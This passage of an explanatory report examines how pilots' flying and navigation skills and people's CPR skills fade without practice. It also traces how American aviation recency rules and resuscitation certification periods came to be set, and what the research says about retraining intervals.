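The tracking data are worrying even without the benchmark. Six hours in eight months is very little flying. Of the 74 airplanes that flew less than 51 hours and had a published stall speed, only seven made a flight that looked like slow-flight practice. But the researchers tracked airplanes, not people. An owner may fly a friend's airplane or practise with an instructor in another one, and someone else may fly the owner's.

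### Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots fly regularly, but an autopilot moves the controls for most of the flight and a flight management computer navigates. If skills last only through use, an airline pilot could lose the skill of flying by hand while working full time.

Casner and colleagues tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at NASA. On average, the pilots had 17,844 hours of experience and had flown 623 hours in the past year. All had trained thoroughly in hand-flying early in their careers, but by the time of the study only two ever practised it with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot where to steer, turned off.

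During arrival, the pilots missed 8 percent of their assigned speeds by more than ten knots with the autopilot on, 23 percent when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 15 percent when they flew by hand without it. In the same three conditions, they missed 2, 10 and 10 percent of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. Each condition had 48 speed assignments and 48 altitude assignments, so these differences could be due to chance. The pilots did worse when they broke off an approach and climbed away, one of the busiest moments in flying. They missed 38 percent of the assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 6 percent in the other.

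Navigation without the computer went much worse. Four of the 16 pilots failed to set the final course to the runway, seven misjudged the point where they had to give up the approach if they could not see the runway, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot got through the arrival, approach and climb-away without any of the navigation errors the researchers scored. The pilots had no trouble operating the older navigation radios, but they made errors because they did not check the chart and did not work out what to do next.

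The researchers also made instruments fail without the usual warnings. When all the airspeed readings became false, every pilot said that something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 kept following the readings until the stall warning sounded. Half the pilots triggered the stall warning four or more times. Those who practised such problems in their airline's regular training did no better than the others.

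Casner and colleagues conclude that hand-flying skills had stayed mostly intact while thinking skills had not, much as Mengelkoch's group found. But nobody had tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and the study had no comparison group from less automated airplanes, so a pilot who set the wrong course may have lost the skill or may never have been very good at it. The study's one piece of evidence for disuse is that pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This could mean that pilots who stop following the computer's work lose the ability to do it themselves, or simply that inattentive people make more mistakes on the day.

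In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an approach by hand, using only the basic instruments. They compared captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew the approach less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or the time since flight school.

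An earlier paper, *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days and the first officers 16.6. On the final approach, seven of the captains and two of the first officers exceeded the limits set for a licensing test. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviations were also more than twice as large as the first officers', which was a clear difference.

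At that pace the captains would make about ten landings in 90 days, more than three times what the American passenger rule requires. A quarter of them still flew outside licensing limits. Lack of practice may not be the only cause. The captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers and flew a much heavier airplane. Their last two simulator sessions had also dealt more with decisions, while the first officers' had included hand-flying. Haslbeck and Hoermann tested both ranks on both fleets, so they could largely separate the effect of fleet from the effects of age and rank, though long-haul pilots still fly different airplanes from short-haul pilots.

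### Why the simulator studies disagree

The findings disagree partly because the teams counted errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted a pilot as off the approach path only when the needle reached the end of its scale, so a pilot could become noticeably less precise and still pass. Haslbeck's teams measured every deviation and used the much tighter licensing limit. They also compared pilots with little recent practice to pilots with plenty, while Casner and colleagues compared the same 16 pilots with and without their aids.

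Who took part may also matter. The 747 pilots volunteered, while the airline rostered Haslbeck and colleagues' pilots for the simulator as part of their duties to avoid over-representing confident pilots, who are more likely to volunteer. Together, the studies suggest that hand-flying skills decline gradually and visibly but do not disappear. Even Casner and colleagues recommend more practice on basic instruments, although their results give more cause for concern about navigation and diagnosis, which Haslbeck's teams did not set out to test.

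The obvious remedy is more hand-flying on ordinary flights, but many airlines discourage or forbid it, according to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*. Some pilots also avoid it because they fear that an untidy approach will show up in the airline's flight data.

### The COVID-19 pause in one airline's flight data

Those flight data let researchers study a whole airline losing practice at once. Airliners record hundreds of values per flight, and software flags an event when one of them, such as speed or rate of descent, crosses a set limit. Li, Nichanian and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the impacts of COVID-19 on aviation safety*, analysed 4,761 such events from 123,140 flights by one international airline between June 2019 and May 2021. Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, in *Analysis of event severity of Flight Data Monitoring versus pilots' reporting rate*,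 used the same airline's data. The table draws on both papers. Runway-excursion precursors are events, such as an unstable approach or a long landing, that make an airplane more likely to leave the runway.

| Period | Flights | All events per 10,000 flights | Runway-excursion precursors per 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to January 2020 | 82,819 | 352 | 164 |
| February to September 2020 | 26,128 | 508 | 255 |
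| October 2020 to May 2021 | 14,193 | 365 | 211 |

There were too many flights for chance to explain the rise in 2020. Li and colleagues attribute much of it to pilots who were out of practice. They point out that events increased first on short-haul airplanes, where flying had dropped most sharply, and only later on long-haul ones, which had kept flying to carry cargo.

The last period is harder to explain this way. The airline flew barely half as much as in the months before, so its pilots should have been even rustier, yet the overall rate returned almost to normal. Extra training may have worked, as Nichanian and colleagues believe, or the airline may have given the remaining flights to fewer pilots, who then stayed in practice. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because they count flights and don't show how long each pilot had been away.

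EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that the mix of cargo and passenger flights also changed in 2020 and that airplanes took off lighter, which complicates any comparison of flight-data events over time. With so little traffic, controllers also offered pilots shorter routes to the runway, which left less time to slow down and descend. Nichanian and colleagues cite a study of Paris Charles de Gaulle airport, where the share of unusual approaches rose by half while traffic fell by 90 percent. Even a pilot in perfect practice could have set off more events under those conditions. Li and colleagues did not examine the weather either.

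Nichanian and colleagues also cite pilots who recalled that their handling skills had returned quickly but that their ability to manage information and workload had taken longer to recover. That matches the 1971 experiment, though pilots don't always judge their own skills accurately.

### Looking for skill loss in accidents

None of these studies compared accidents among pilots with more and less recent practice. Airline accidents are too rare for that comparison. Flight Safety Foundation's *2021 Safety Report* (2022) lists 44 accidents worldwide that year in commercial flights by airplanes certified for 14 or more passengers, 11 of them fatal, at a time when pilots around the world were returning from long breaks. Even if out-of-practice crews had twice the usual risk, it would probably not show up in so few accidents with so many possible causes. Flight-data events are common enough to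 count, but most of these precursors never lead to an accident, and nobody knows how many extra accidents a rise from 164 to 255 would cause.

Reports from pilots cannot fill the gap, because in the airline's data pilots filed a safety report on only 4.3 percent of runway-excursion precursors. The news article *Pilots haven't flown in months, and they're making mistakes* (Whitley and Kotoky, 2021) describes a pilot back from sick leave who forgot to start the second engine before takeoff and had to abort. Such stories show what can go wrong, but pilots who fly every week also make bad mistakes, and the stories do not show how often they or pilots returning from a break make them.

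Private flying has more accidents, so a link would be easier to find there. The Embry-Riddle researchers found that 53 to 78 percent of accidents involving slow flight were fatal, depending on the period, at least three times the share for other accidents. The rate of fatal accidents from other causes fell clearly between 2008 and 2019, while the decline for slow flight was too small to rule out chance. The researchers think lack of practice is probably part of the reason. But their accident data and flying hours came from different sets of pilots, so they could not check whether the pilots who crashed had flown less than the others.

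Accident investigators have often suspected skill loss. Childs and colleagues describe a National Transportation Safety Board study of light twin-engine airplanes that crashed after one engine failed. Many of the pilots had more than 3,000 flight hours, and the Board concluded that a lack of refresher training might matter more than poor initial training. This is plausible because engines seldom fail and few pilots practise for it. But investigators at the time almost never recorded when a pilot had last practised the task that went wrong. To show that going without practice causes accidents, researchers would need that date for the pilots who crashed and for similar pilots who flew the same kind of trip and landed safely.

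## Recency rules for pilots and where their time limits came from

Decades before the studies in the previous section, American regulators limited how long pilots could go without practice. Two of the periods in their 1945 rules, 90 days and six months, still apply.

### The limits in force today

The table gives the main American limits as they stood in the summer of 2026.

| What the pilot loses | Period | What restarts the period | How to regain the privilege |
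|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying people by day | 90 days | Three takeoffs and three landings | The same, alone or with an instructor |
| Carrying people at night | 90 days | Three takeoffs and three full-stop landings at night | The same, alone or with an instructor |
| Flying by instruments | 6 calendar months | Six instrument approaches, holding, and following courses | The same tasks, or a proficiency check once the shortfall exceeds six months |
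| Acting as pilot in command | 24 calendar months | A flight review with an instructor | A flight review |
| Serving on an airline crew | 90 days | Three takeoffs and landings in the type of airplane, or in a simulator | Three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, some of them harder than usual |

*Flight review*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a review of at least two hours, one on the ground and one in the air. The review must cover the current flying rules, but the instructor chooses the manoeuvres. A pilot who has passed certain other tests in the same period, or completed a phase of an FAA proficiency program, does not need one.

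Private and airline pilots have the same 90-day limit, but an airline pilot who misses it has to do much more to become current again. A private pilot only has to make the three missing landings. For airline pilots, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilot qualification* requires a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and a landing from an instrument approach flown down to the lowest limits the airline may use. A check pilot watches, can ask for more, and must certify that the pilot is proficient. Under this rule, airline pilots therefore need only recent activity to stay current but must show proficiency once they lapse. They also take regular proficiency checks under other rules, so the 90-day count matters much less for them than for private pilots.

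A few provisions in the eCFR adjust the time limit to the pilot's experience or to who is at risk. Some pilots of turbine airplanes built for two or more crew can go six months between night landings if they have at least 1,500 hours and have flown the type for 15 hours in the past 90 days. Pilots who use night-vision goggles must have practised with them in the past two calendar months to carry passengers, or in the past four to fly without passengers.

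The European Union also uses 90 days. To carry passengers, a pilot must have made three takeoffs, approaches and landings in that time, in the same type or class of aircraft or a suitable simulator. To carry them at night, the pilot in command must have made at least one of the three at night or hold an instrument rating. Europe's rating for light single-engine airplanes lasts two years. To extend it without a test, a pilot must fly 12 hours in the second year, make 12 takeoffs and landings, and fly for at least an hour with an instructor, who can observe the pilot's flying.

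### Certificates that ran out every year

Before May 1940, American pilot certificates expired after a year for private pilots and six months for commercial pilots. According to the foreword to the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Air Regulations, Part 20* (1940), a pilot renewed a certificate by bringing an inspector a record of flying time and of a physical examination. The inspector then replaced the old certificate with a new one.

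The Civil Aeronautics Authority, which then regulated civil flying, changed how pilot certificates expired in *Amendment No. 37 of the Civil Air Regulations* (1939), adopted that November. A certificate now lasted indefinitely as long as an inspector endorsed it every year or every six months. If the pilot missed the date, it expired automatically. The foreword attributes the change to the delay in issuing permanent certificates and the cost of issuing renewals. The requirements a pilot had to meet for an endorsement were substantially the same as before.

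In 2024 the FAA did the same for flight instructors. It had been processing, printing and mailing a new certificate to every active instructor at least every 24 months, which it called burdensome, inefficient and costly. AOPA, the private pilots' association, had first petitioned for the change in 1999. The FAA proposed it in 2007, then withdrew the proposal and tried a simpler application form instead.

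Under the 1940 rules, a private pilot needed 15 hours of solo time a year. One who fell short could instead fly five hours in the last 60 days of that year, including at least two with an instructor, who had to certify that the pilot had satisfactorily performed every manoeuvre in the original flight test. A commercial pilot needed ten hours every six months.

An inspector could also end a certificate at any time by refusing to endorse it after an examination. The regulation called this expiry too, although the decision was based on evidence about the individual pilot, as a revocation is.

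An expired certificate became harder to restore over time. The pilot had to meet the flying and medical requirements again and pass a flight test and a written examination on the regulations. The Authority could waive the flight test if the pilot applied within 90 days of the expiry, and the written examination if the pilot applied within a year. Ninety days was therefore already in use as a time limit for waiving a flight test.

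### Five landings in 90 days

After the Civil Aeronautics Board took over the writing of safety rules from the Authority, it issued *Civil Air Regulations, Part 43* (1945), which took effect in July of that year and contained a passenger rule much like today's. Pilots could carry passengers only if they had made at least five takeoffs and five landings to a full stop in the preceding 90 days, in an aircraft of the same type and class with an engine within 50 percent of the same horsepower. Carrying passengers at night required five takeoffs and landings at night. To fly by instruments, a pilot needed six hours of real or simulated instrument flying in the preceding six calendar months.

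Student pilots had the same 90-day limit but a stricter requirement for resuming solo flight. A student who had not flown for that long had to pass a flight check with an instructor before going solo again. Instructors had to have taught for ten hours in the past 12 months or shown the regulator that they were still proficient. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Recent experience requirements for flight instructor certification* now sets that period at 24 calendar months.

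The same booklet also set time limits for equipment. An airplane needed an inspection every 12 months, and one flown for hire needed another after every 100 hours in the air. A rigger had to have repacked any emergency parachute within the past 60 days. After a repair that might have changed how an airplane flew, a pilot had to test it before anyone carried passengers in it. This last requirement is an event trigger, meaning that a change or incident makes a new check necessary, rather than a date. Since equipment has no skills to lose, the Board evidently did not use time limits only to guard against forgetting.

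### Whether research set the periods

The 90-day and six-month periods were both in force in 1945, before Mengelkoch's group published its experiment on instrument flying in 1971 and before the FAA's study of new private pilots appeared in 1983. These dates make it hard to accept that the length of the periods reflects research on how well pilots retain their skills, although Casner and colleagues, who tested the 747 pilots described in the previous section, present recency rules as a reflection of such research.

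The Board gave no reasons for its figures in the 1945 regulation. It may have drawn on wartime training experience or unpublished work, but regulators may simply have reused periods that inspectors and pilots already knew from older rules. Ninety days had been the grace period before a flight test, and six months had been the life of a commercial certificate. No document from the time confirms that they reused these periods, but this explanation fits the record better than the idea that the limits came from measurements of skill loss.

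Casner and colleagues could still be right in a looser sense, since the rules and the research share the premise that unused skills fade. Later research could also have given regulators a reason to keep the existing time limits. But the changes regulators made to the private pilots' rules after 1945 mostly concerned what pilots had to do within the 90 days or six months, and the FAA's recorded reasons for those changes were cost, convenience and expert judgment.

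### The flight review of 1973

By 1973 the requirement had dropped from five landings to three, and they no longer all had to end in a full stop. In January of that year the FAA revised its pilot rules to add the biennial flight review, in which another person checks the pilot. The review became compulsory for anyone acting as pilot in command after November 1, 1974.

The FAA's *Part 61 (Revised) Certification* (1973), a circular explaining the changes, describes the review's purpose as giving every pilot a chance to fly with an instructor of their choice every 24 months for an appraisal. The review had no minimum length and no required manoeuvres. A pilot who thought the instructor's judgment unfair could go to another instructor. The FAA wanted the aviation industry to run the reviews because it had neither the desire nor the staff to do so itself.

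The circular describes the review in two ways that do not fit together well. It calls the review a currency requirement, essentially the same as three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, but also says the instructor should determine the pilot's overall flying ability and knowledge. An instructor may find serious faults that a count of landings could not show, yet cannot record a failure. The circular does not explain why the period is 24 months.

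### The annual review that never took effect

The FAA later tried to shorten that period for less experienced pilots. The plan grew partly out of a 1982 petition from the National Association of Flight Instructors for a new, simpler kind of pilot certificate. In 1985 the FAA proposed creating the certificate and requiring its holders to take an hour of ground instruction and an hour of flight instruction every year. The requirement would also apply to private pilots who had no instrument rating and fewer than 400 hours.

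AOPA objected that these pilots' accidents did not differ significantly from those of pilots in general. The FAA interpreted the figures differently and adopted the annual review in March 1989. Within four months, AOPA and the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents builders and flyers of light aircraft, had petitioned for its removal. That July, Secretary of Transportation Samuel Skinner promised at the association's convention in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, that the FAA would re-examine its data. The FAA recounts these events in its 1992 proposal to drop the rule, *Amendment of the Annual and Biennial Flight Review Requirements*.

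The FAA finished its second look in March 1990. It had based its case on a table of accidents involving private pilots between 1976 and 1981, sorted by the pilots' age and total flying time. The agency had set the cutoff at 400 hours because each of the first four 100-hour bands had more accidents than any later band up to 999 hours. But the table did not show how much flying the pilots in each band did.

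Suppose pilots with fewer than 100 hours have 200 accidents in a year and pilots with 800 to 900 hours have 50. If the first group also flies four times as many hours in total, both groups have the same accident rate per hour. The less experienced group could easily fly more in total, because many pilots stop long before 800 hours and those who get that far have all passed through the lower bands first. The accident totals could therefore fall from band to band even if experience made no difference to safety. The table also combined pilots with and without instrument ratings, although the rule applied only to private pilots without one.

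All this showed only that the FAA did not know whether inexperienced pilots were as safe as others. The agency postponed the rule's compliance date twice, first to August 1991 and then to August 31, 1993. In its 1992 proposal, it estimated that dropping the annual review would affect about 129,600 pilots and save them $6.4 million that year.

Of the 49 people and organizations that commented, 16 supported the withdrawal and five opposed it. The opponents included the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, the airline pilots' union, and the instructors' association whose petition had started the process. They argued that annual training had value for all pilots. The FAA answered in *Amendment of the Annual and Biennial Flight Review Requirements* (1993) that it would not keep the requirement without an analysis that supported it for a particular group. The agency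 had postponed compliance until August 31, 1993, and the withdrawal took effect that day, so no pilot ever had to take an annual review.

The FAA was right to withdraw a rule it could no longer justify, but it did not hold its other decisions to the same standard. In the same document, it set a new minimum of one hour on the ground and one in the air for every pilot's biennial review. It worried that some reviews were only a short chat and a ten-minute flight with a single landing. The worry was sensible, and the new minimum added little work because most instructors were thought to spend two hours already. Still, the FAA offered no count of inadequate reviews and no evidence that longer ones prevented accidents. Five commenters, including the instructors' association, said the agency should finish its studies first.

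The agency also praised Wings, its voluntary training program, for reducing accidents among participants, and cited ten deaths among 45,000 pilots since 1979. It again did not report how many hours they flew. Pilots who volunteer for extra training may already be more careful than others, so the low number is weak evidence that the training reduced accidents.

Two commenters proposed tying the annual review to how much a pilot flew. One suggested it for anyone who flew less than 20 hours a year, the other for anyone with fewer than about 24 flights and 12 hours. Neither supplied statistics, and the FAA passed the question to a working group. Still, these proposals have a better rationale than the 400-hour threshold, which measured lifetime experience. That threshold would have required the review for a new pilot who flew every weekend but not for a 500-hour pilot who had barely flown all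 year. The proposals also resemble the 1940 rule, which required pilots with fewer than 15 hours in the year to go to an instructor.

In 1992 the FAA had three studies under way that might have settled the matter. One was to collect data on how much private pilots flew, and another was to compare accident rates with pilots' recent and total flying time. By the time of the 1993 rule, a joint committee of the FAA and industry groups had replaced the studies. Its instructions were to look for non-regulatory solutions where possible.

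### From six hours to six approaches

The FAA's next major revision, *Pilot, Flight Instructor, Ground Instructor, and Pilot School Certification Rules* (1997), changed what instrument pilots had to do within their six months. The 1973 rules had kept the six hours of instrument flying required in 1945 and added six instrument approaches. The 1997 rules dropped the hours requirement but kept the approaches. They also added holding, which means flying a set pattern while waiting for clearance to continue, and intercepting and following a course with navigation equipment.

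Counting tasks makes more sense than counting hours, because a pilot can fly straight and level for most of an hour in cloud. The FAA argued that specific tasks improve proficiency. It also wanted to save pilots money by letting them meet the requirement in less time. More than 200 of the roughly 385 comments opposed the proposal, and some commenters feared that staying current would become harder and more expensive.

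AOPA accepted the six approaches but questioned the need for holding, since pilots outside the airlines seldom have to do it. The FAA kept the holding requirement. The rarity of holding is a reason to include it in a recency rule, because ordinary flying keeps pilots in practice only at tasks that come up often.

The FAA also accepted objections about another rare task, recovering from an unusual attitude, such as an unintended steep bank or dive. Several organizations argued that this belonged in training or the flight review and that pilots should not practise it without a safety pilot. The FAA agreed that the extra cost would bring only questionable safety benefits. In both cases it was weighing opinions. The preparatory study for the revision, which listed the knowledge and skills pilots needed, took most of its data from experts' views of how important each skill was, which do not show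 how quickly the skill fades.

The agency also proposed tightening the passenger rule by requiring every landing to end in a full stop, as in 1945, and to follow a flight around the airport's traffic pattern at the recommended height. About 65 percent of the more than 170 comments were against the idea. AOPA saw no evidence that full-stop landings were safer than touching down and taking off again, and helicopter operators pointed out that they often do not use traffic patterns. The FAA withdrew the proposal because it could not justify the cost and expected more congestion at airports. It kept the full-stop requirement for night landings and for airplanes with a tailwheel.

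### Extra time in emergencies

Regulators have also extended deadlines that pilots could not reasonably meet. The FAA gave pilots more time in 2001, after the government restricted private flying in response to the September 11 attacks. In 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic made it hard to sit in a small cockpit with an instructor, the FAA gave pilots whose flight reviews were due that spring three more calendar months. To qualify, pilots needed at least ten hours as pilot in command in the year before the review was due and had to complete online safety courses.

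The FAA's extension replaced an instructor's judgment with a count of flight hours and some study at home. Neither shows whether a pilot can still handle an engine failure. But the hours requirement excluded the pilots most likely to be rusty, and the extension lasted only three months, while a review is normally valid for 24. Offering the same extension to a pilot who had not flown for two years would have been much harder to defend.

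The FAA also gives relief to Americans serving abroad in support of military operations, both while they serve and for six calendar months after they return to the United States. It first did so through a special regulation, a kind of rule it normally uses for temporary problems. In 2024 it made the relief permanent because overseas operations had continued and some personnel still could not renew their certificates on time.

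The FAA extends the deadline for flight instructors deployed overseas because it would be unfair to penalize them for being deployed, not because they retain their skills any better. An instructor who spends a year at a desk overseas without flying loses skill as fast as one who spends it at a desk in Ohio. Fairness is a respectable reason for the extension, but it means that the date on which authority lapses partly reflects what regulators think they can fairly ask of people.

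### What three landings catch and miss

The passenger rule works best after a long break from flying. The pilot's first landing after the break is likely to be the worst, and the rule keeps passengers out of the airplane for it. People often recover a lost skill within a few attempts, so the three required landings may restore much of the pilot's landing skill as well as prove recent activity. Landings are also reasonable to practise because they were among the tasks on which performance declined most in the FAA's 1983 study.

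The rule is a much weaker sign of general proficiency. Three landings on June 1 keep a pilot legal through August 30, even if the pilot doesn't fly again in that time. Each circuit of the airport takes about ten minutes, so a pilot could repeat the three landings every 90 days with roughly two hours of flying a year. The flight review adds an average of half an hour of flying a year. A private pilot can therefore meet both requirements in about two and a half hours a year, a sixth of the solo time that the 1940 rules normally required.

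Those hours need not include the procedural skills that faded first in the 1971 experiment. A pilot who circles a familiar airport does not have to plan a route, divert around a storm or decide what to do when the engine stops. Changing 90 days to 60 would not help with these skills, because the pilot would only make the same three landings more often.

The flight review could fill the gap, since an instructor can simulate an engine failure or send the pilot somewhere unfamiliar, but the instructor decides whether to do so. In 1993 the National Transportation Safety Board asked for specific required content, and another commenter wanted a standard curriculum. The FAA refused, arguing that instructors need to tailor the review to each pilot's abilities, experience and aircraft. That argument has some merit, because a pilot who flies from short grass strips needs different practice from one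 who uses large airports. But a short list of required emergencies would still leave most of a two-hour review open. Even a well-designed review comes only every 24 months, and the new pilots in the 1983 study had lost much of their skill well before that.

The navigation errors of the working 747 pilots suggest that regular flying does not prevent skill decay either. The airline rule requires a simulated engine failure and a low approach only from pilots who have let their 90 days run out. Pilots who stay current have to get that practice from the airline's other training and checks.

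## How fast resuscitation skills fade and how often to retrain

American certificates in basic and advanced life support last two years, according to RQI Partners, a company that sells resuscitation training. That is eight times the 90-day limit for pilots who carry passengers, yet most certificate holders get far less practice than pilots do.

Basic courses teach cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which means pressing on the chest and giving breaths to keep some blood and oxygen moving after the heart stops. They also teach people to use an automated defibrillator, which delivers an electric shock. Advanced courses add drugs, airway equipment and team leadership. The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), the training chapter of its current guidelines, reports more than 600,000 cardiac arrests a year in the United States, while millions of people take a course. In *Personalized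 Training Schedules for Retention and Sustainment of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2022) followed more than 300 nursing students for months after their training and recorded only 13 who gave CPR in a real arrest.

### What a manikin measures

Under current standards, a rescuer should press an adult's chest down 50 to 60 millimetres, 100 to 120 times a minute, and let it rise fully after each compression. Each breath must also be large enough. Sensors in a training manikin can record all of this, which is useful because, as the American Heart Association notes, people who judge CPR by eye are often wrong.

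Some studies instead measure how long the rescuer takes to start compressions or give a shock. Others use a written test or a checklist of steps, such as checking for breathing and calling for help. Scores on these measures fall at different speeds, so saying that CPR skills last three months or a year means little without specifying the measure.

### Knowledge outlasts technique

Knowledge fades slowly. In the trial *Traditional versus blended CPR training program*, trainees knew slightly less after six months but had lost no more by twelve, and they still knew enough. *Spaced Versus Massed Learning in Resuscitation Training (EIT #1601)* (Yeung, Djarv and colleagues, 2020) reviews another trial, in which ambulance workers took a two-day course on resuscitating children. The workers' average score on a 33-question test fell from 31.1 to 29.6 in three months.

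Technique usually fades sooner. The American Heart Association says the first losses can appear as early as three months, and *First aid skill retention of first responders within the workplace* found that many first aid skills had deteriorated after 30 days. The timing varies, though. In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, students without extra practice still compressed the chest 39.6 millimetres on average after nine months, but only 36.5 by the twelfth. The rescue breaths they gave were too small throughout the year.

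Only 5 percent of medical students could pass a test two years after certification, according to an often-quoted result that Tatel cites as evidence that medical skills decay. The result comes from *Retention of first aid and basic life support skills in undergraduate medical students* (de Ruijter, Biersteker and colleagues, 2014), a study of first-year students in Nijmegen, in the Netherlands, who had taken a 16-hour course and passed an exam. The researchers randomly picked 120 of them, tested 94 after about 11 months and retested 66 of those after about 26 months. Each student faced two first aid stations, which counted as one result, and a CPR station.

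| Result | After about 11 months (94 students) | After about 26 months (66 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both first aid and CPR | 2% | 5% |
| Passed CPR only | 18% | 32% |
| Passed first aid only | 12% | 14% |
| Failed both | 68% | 50% |

The 5 percent were three students who passed everything. Of the 66 students, 24, or 36 percent, passed the CPR test, including those who failed first aid. Neither figure measures decay over two years without practice, because all the students took a compulsory refresher course between the two tests. The result after 11 months is better evidence of decay, when only 19 of 94 students, or 20 percent, passed CPR.

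Most of the students who failed still knew what to do. At the first follow-up, all of them started CPR when they should have, and 89 percent called the emergency services. They failed mainly because their breaths were too small or their compressions were shallower than 40 millimetres or deeper than 50. The instrument pilots in the 1971 experiment showed almost the reverse pattern, keeping their control skills but forgetting the procedures. But CPR has a short procedure and unusually tight physical limits, and these students had practised the movements for only a few hours.

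The required depth of chest compressions has also changed. De Ruijter and colleagues used the 2005 European guidelines, while recent trials require 50 to 60 millimetres. A student who learned to press 45 millimetres deep and still does so would fail today. Refresher courses therefore sometimes have to replace a skill that people remember well.

The standard a hospital sets also affects how long a card can reasonably last. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method in Team Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Skills* cites a study of 205 medical students who retained an average of 90 percent of their training after one month, 74 percent after 18 months and 62 percent after 30. Some researchers conclude that people can wait 18 to 24 months before retraining and still keep at least 70 percent. A hospital satisfied with 70 percent could defend the two-year card on those figures,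 but a hospital that wants nearly every compression to be correct could not.

The evidence on advanced courses is thinner and mostly concerns the care of children and newborns. One trial that Yeung and colleagues review involved nurses and respiratory therapists who were due to renew their certification in advanced life support for children. On a simulated emergency scored out of 42, those who took the usual one-day course improved only from 14.3 to 14.9 points, while those who trained in six sessions over six months improved from 16.3 to 22.4. If the usual course does so little, what people do to renew their certification may matter more than how long it stays valid.

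### Monthly, quarterly and yearly practice

*Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (Anderson and colleagues, 2019) compared nurses randomly assigned to practise every month, every three months, every six months or once a year. The nurses came from operating rooms, intensive care, the emergency room and ordinary wards at a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario. In each session they did two minutes of CPR on a manikin, with a visual display and a coach, and repeated it until they reached the standard or had made three attempts.

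The researchers called CPR excellent if at least 90 percent of compressions had the right depth, at least 90 percent had the right rate and at least 90 percent had a full release. The groups performed about equally well at the start. The table shows how many nurses met this standard after a year.

| Practice interval | Nurses tested | Met the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26 | 15 (58%) |
| 3 months | 46 | 12 (26%) |
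| 6 months | 47 | 10 (21%) |
| 12 months | 48 | 7 (15%) |

The monthly group did clearly better than each of the other three groups. The differences among those three are small enough to be due to chance.

However, far fewer nurses finished in the monthly group, which Yeung and colleagues confirm had the highest dropout rate. The trial's registry entry, Health Sciences North's *Optimal Training Frequency for Attainment and Maintenance of High-quality CPR*, gives a recruitment target of 244 nurses, but the analysis included 167. If the four groups began at the same size, at least 22 nurses left the monthly one. If all of them had failed the final test, the monthly group's success rate would have been at most 31 percent, not far above the three-month group's 26 percent. This assumption is pessimistic, but nurses who keep attending every month are probably keener or better at CPR than those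 who stop.

The monthly group also had more practice in total, and more recently, than the others, so the trial can't show whether the nurses needed monthly sessions all year or would have done as well with a burst of practice shortly before the test. Even with monthly coaching, two in five missed the standard. The hospital wanted to find the longest interval that would keep CPR up to the guidelines, and on this strict measure none of the four intervals did so for every nurse.

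A smaller trial by Lin and colleagues, with 87 participants, had very similar results. After a year, 54 percent of those who practiced regularly performed excellent CPR, compared with 15 percent of those who didn't. Dropout alone is therefore less likely to explain the Canadian result.

Looser measures suggest that people can practise less often. Sullivan and colleagues gave some nurses regular 15-minute practice sessions and timed how long nurses took to start compressions in a simulated arrest. The median was 33 seconds for nurses with only the standard course, 21 for those who practised every six months, 14 for every three months and 13 for every two. Practising every two months instead of every three therefore saved only one second.

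Even one refresher helped laypeople. Nishiyama and colleagues taught CPR to laypeople in 45 minutes and gave half of them a 15-minute refresher after six months. After a year, the refreshed group made an average of 69 correct compressions in two minutes, against 36 for the others. The two groups started compressions about equally fast and used the defibrillator equally well, which is another sign that people remember what to do for longer than they can do it well.

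According to the abstract of the published version, *Spaced learning versus massed learning in resuscitation*, Yeung and colleagues found 17 studies that compared training spread over time with training in a single block, and 15 favoured spreading it out. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome, because the studies had serious risks of bias and differed too much to combine. Lee (2026), in *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*, reached a similar conclusion from 20 studies, but most of these tested teaching methods rather than intervals, and the 20 did not include the Canadian trial.

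### Personal schedules and newer trials

Oermann's group ran the largest of the newer trials, with 475 nursing students at ten American schools. *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues, 2020) describes the first phase, in which students had four sessions spaced by a day, a week, a month or three months. Students who trained daily or weekly did better on compressions at the end of the four sessions but got worse over the next three to six months, while those who trained monthly or quarterly held steady. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, longer spacing led to better performance by then, but the paper's own analysis found no significant difference between the schedules for compressions.

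The students then refreshed their skills for a year, either every three months, every six months or on a personal schedule set by software from the US Air Force's research laboratory. The software fitted a curve of learning and forgetting to each student's past compression scores and predicted when the next score would fall to the pass mark of 75 out of 100. A student who was not yet scoring consistently above 75 came back after a week. Others could wait until the predicted date, up to six months.

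After the year, students on the three-month and personal schedules scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on compressions than those on the six-month schedule. Students on the personal schedule did no better on average than those on the three-month one, but their scores varied less at the final test. Only 225 of the 475 students completed the trial, mostly because students graduated and moved away. Laerdal, which makes the manikins, paid for the study and supplied the equipment.

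The most useful result for anyone setting a time limit may be how much students' personal intervals before the first refresher varied. Most were close to either a week or six months, the shortest and longest the software allowed. The average was 129 days, but a single date set there would have suited few students.

*Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills* (Silva, Couto and colleagues, 2025) found no difference between three- and six-month retraining intervals and suggests that six months may be enough. But the estimated share of compressions at the right depth was 83 percent for three months and 75 percent for six. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the study may have missed a real difference.

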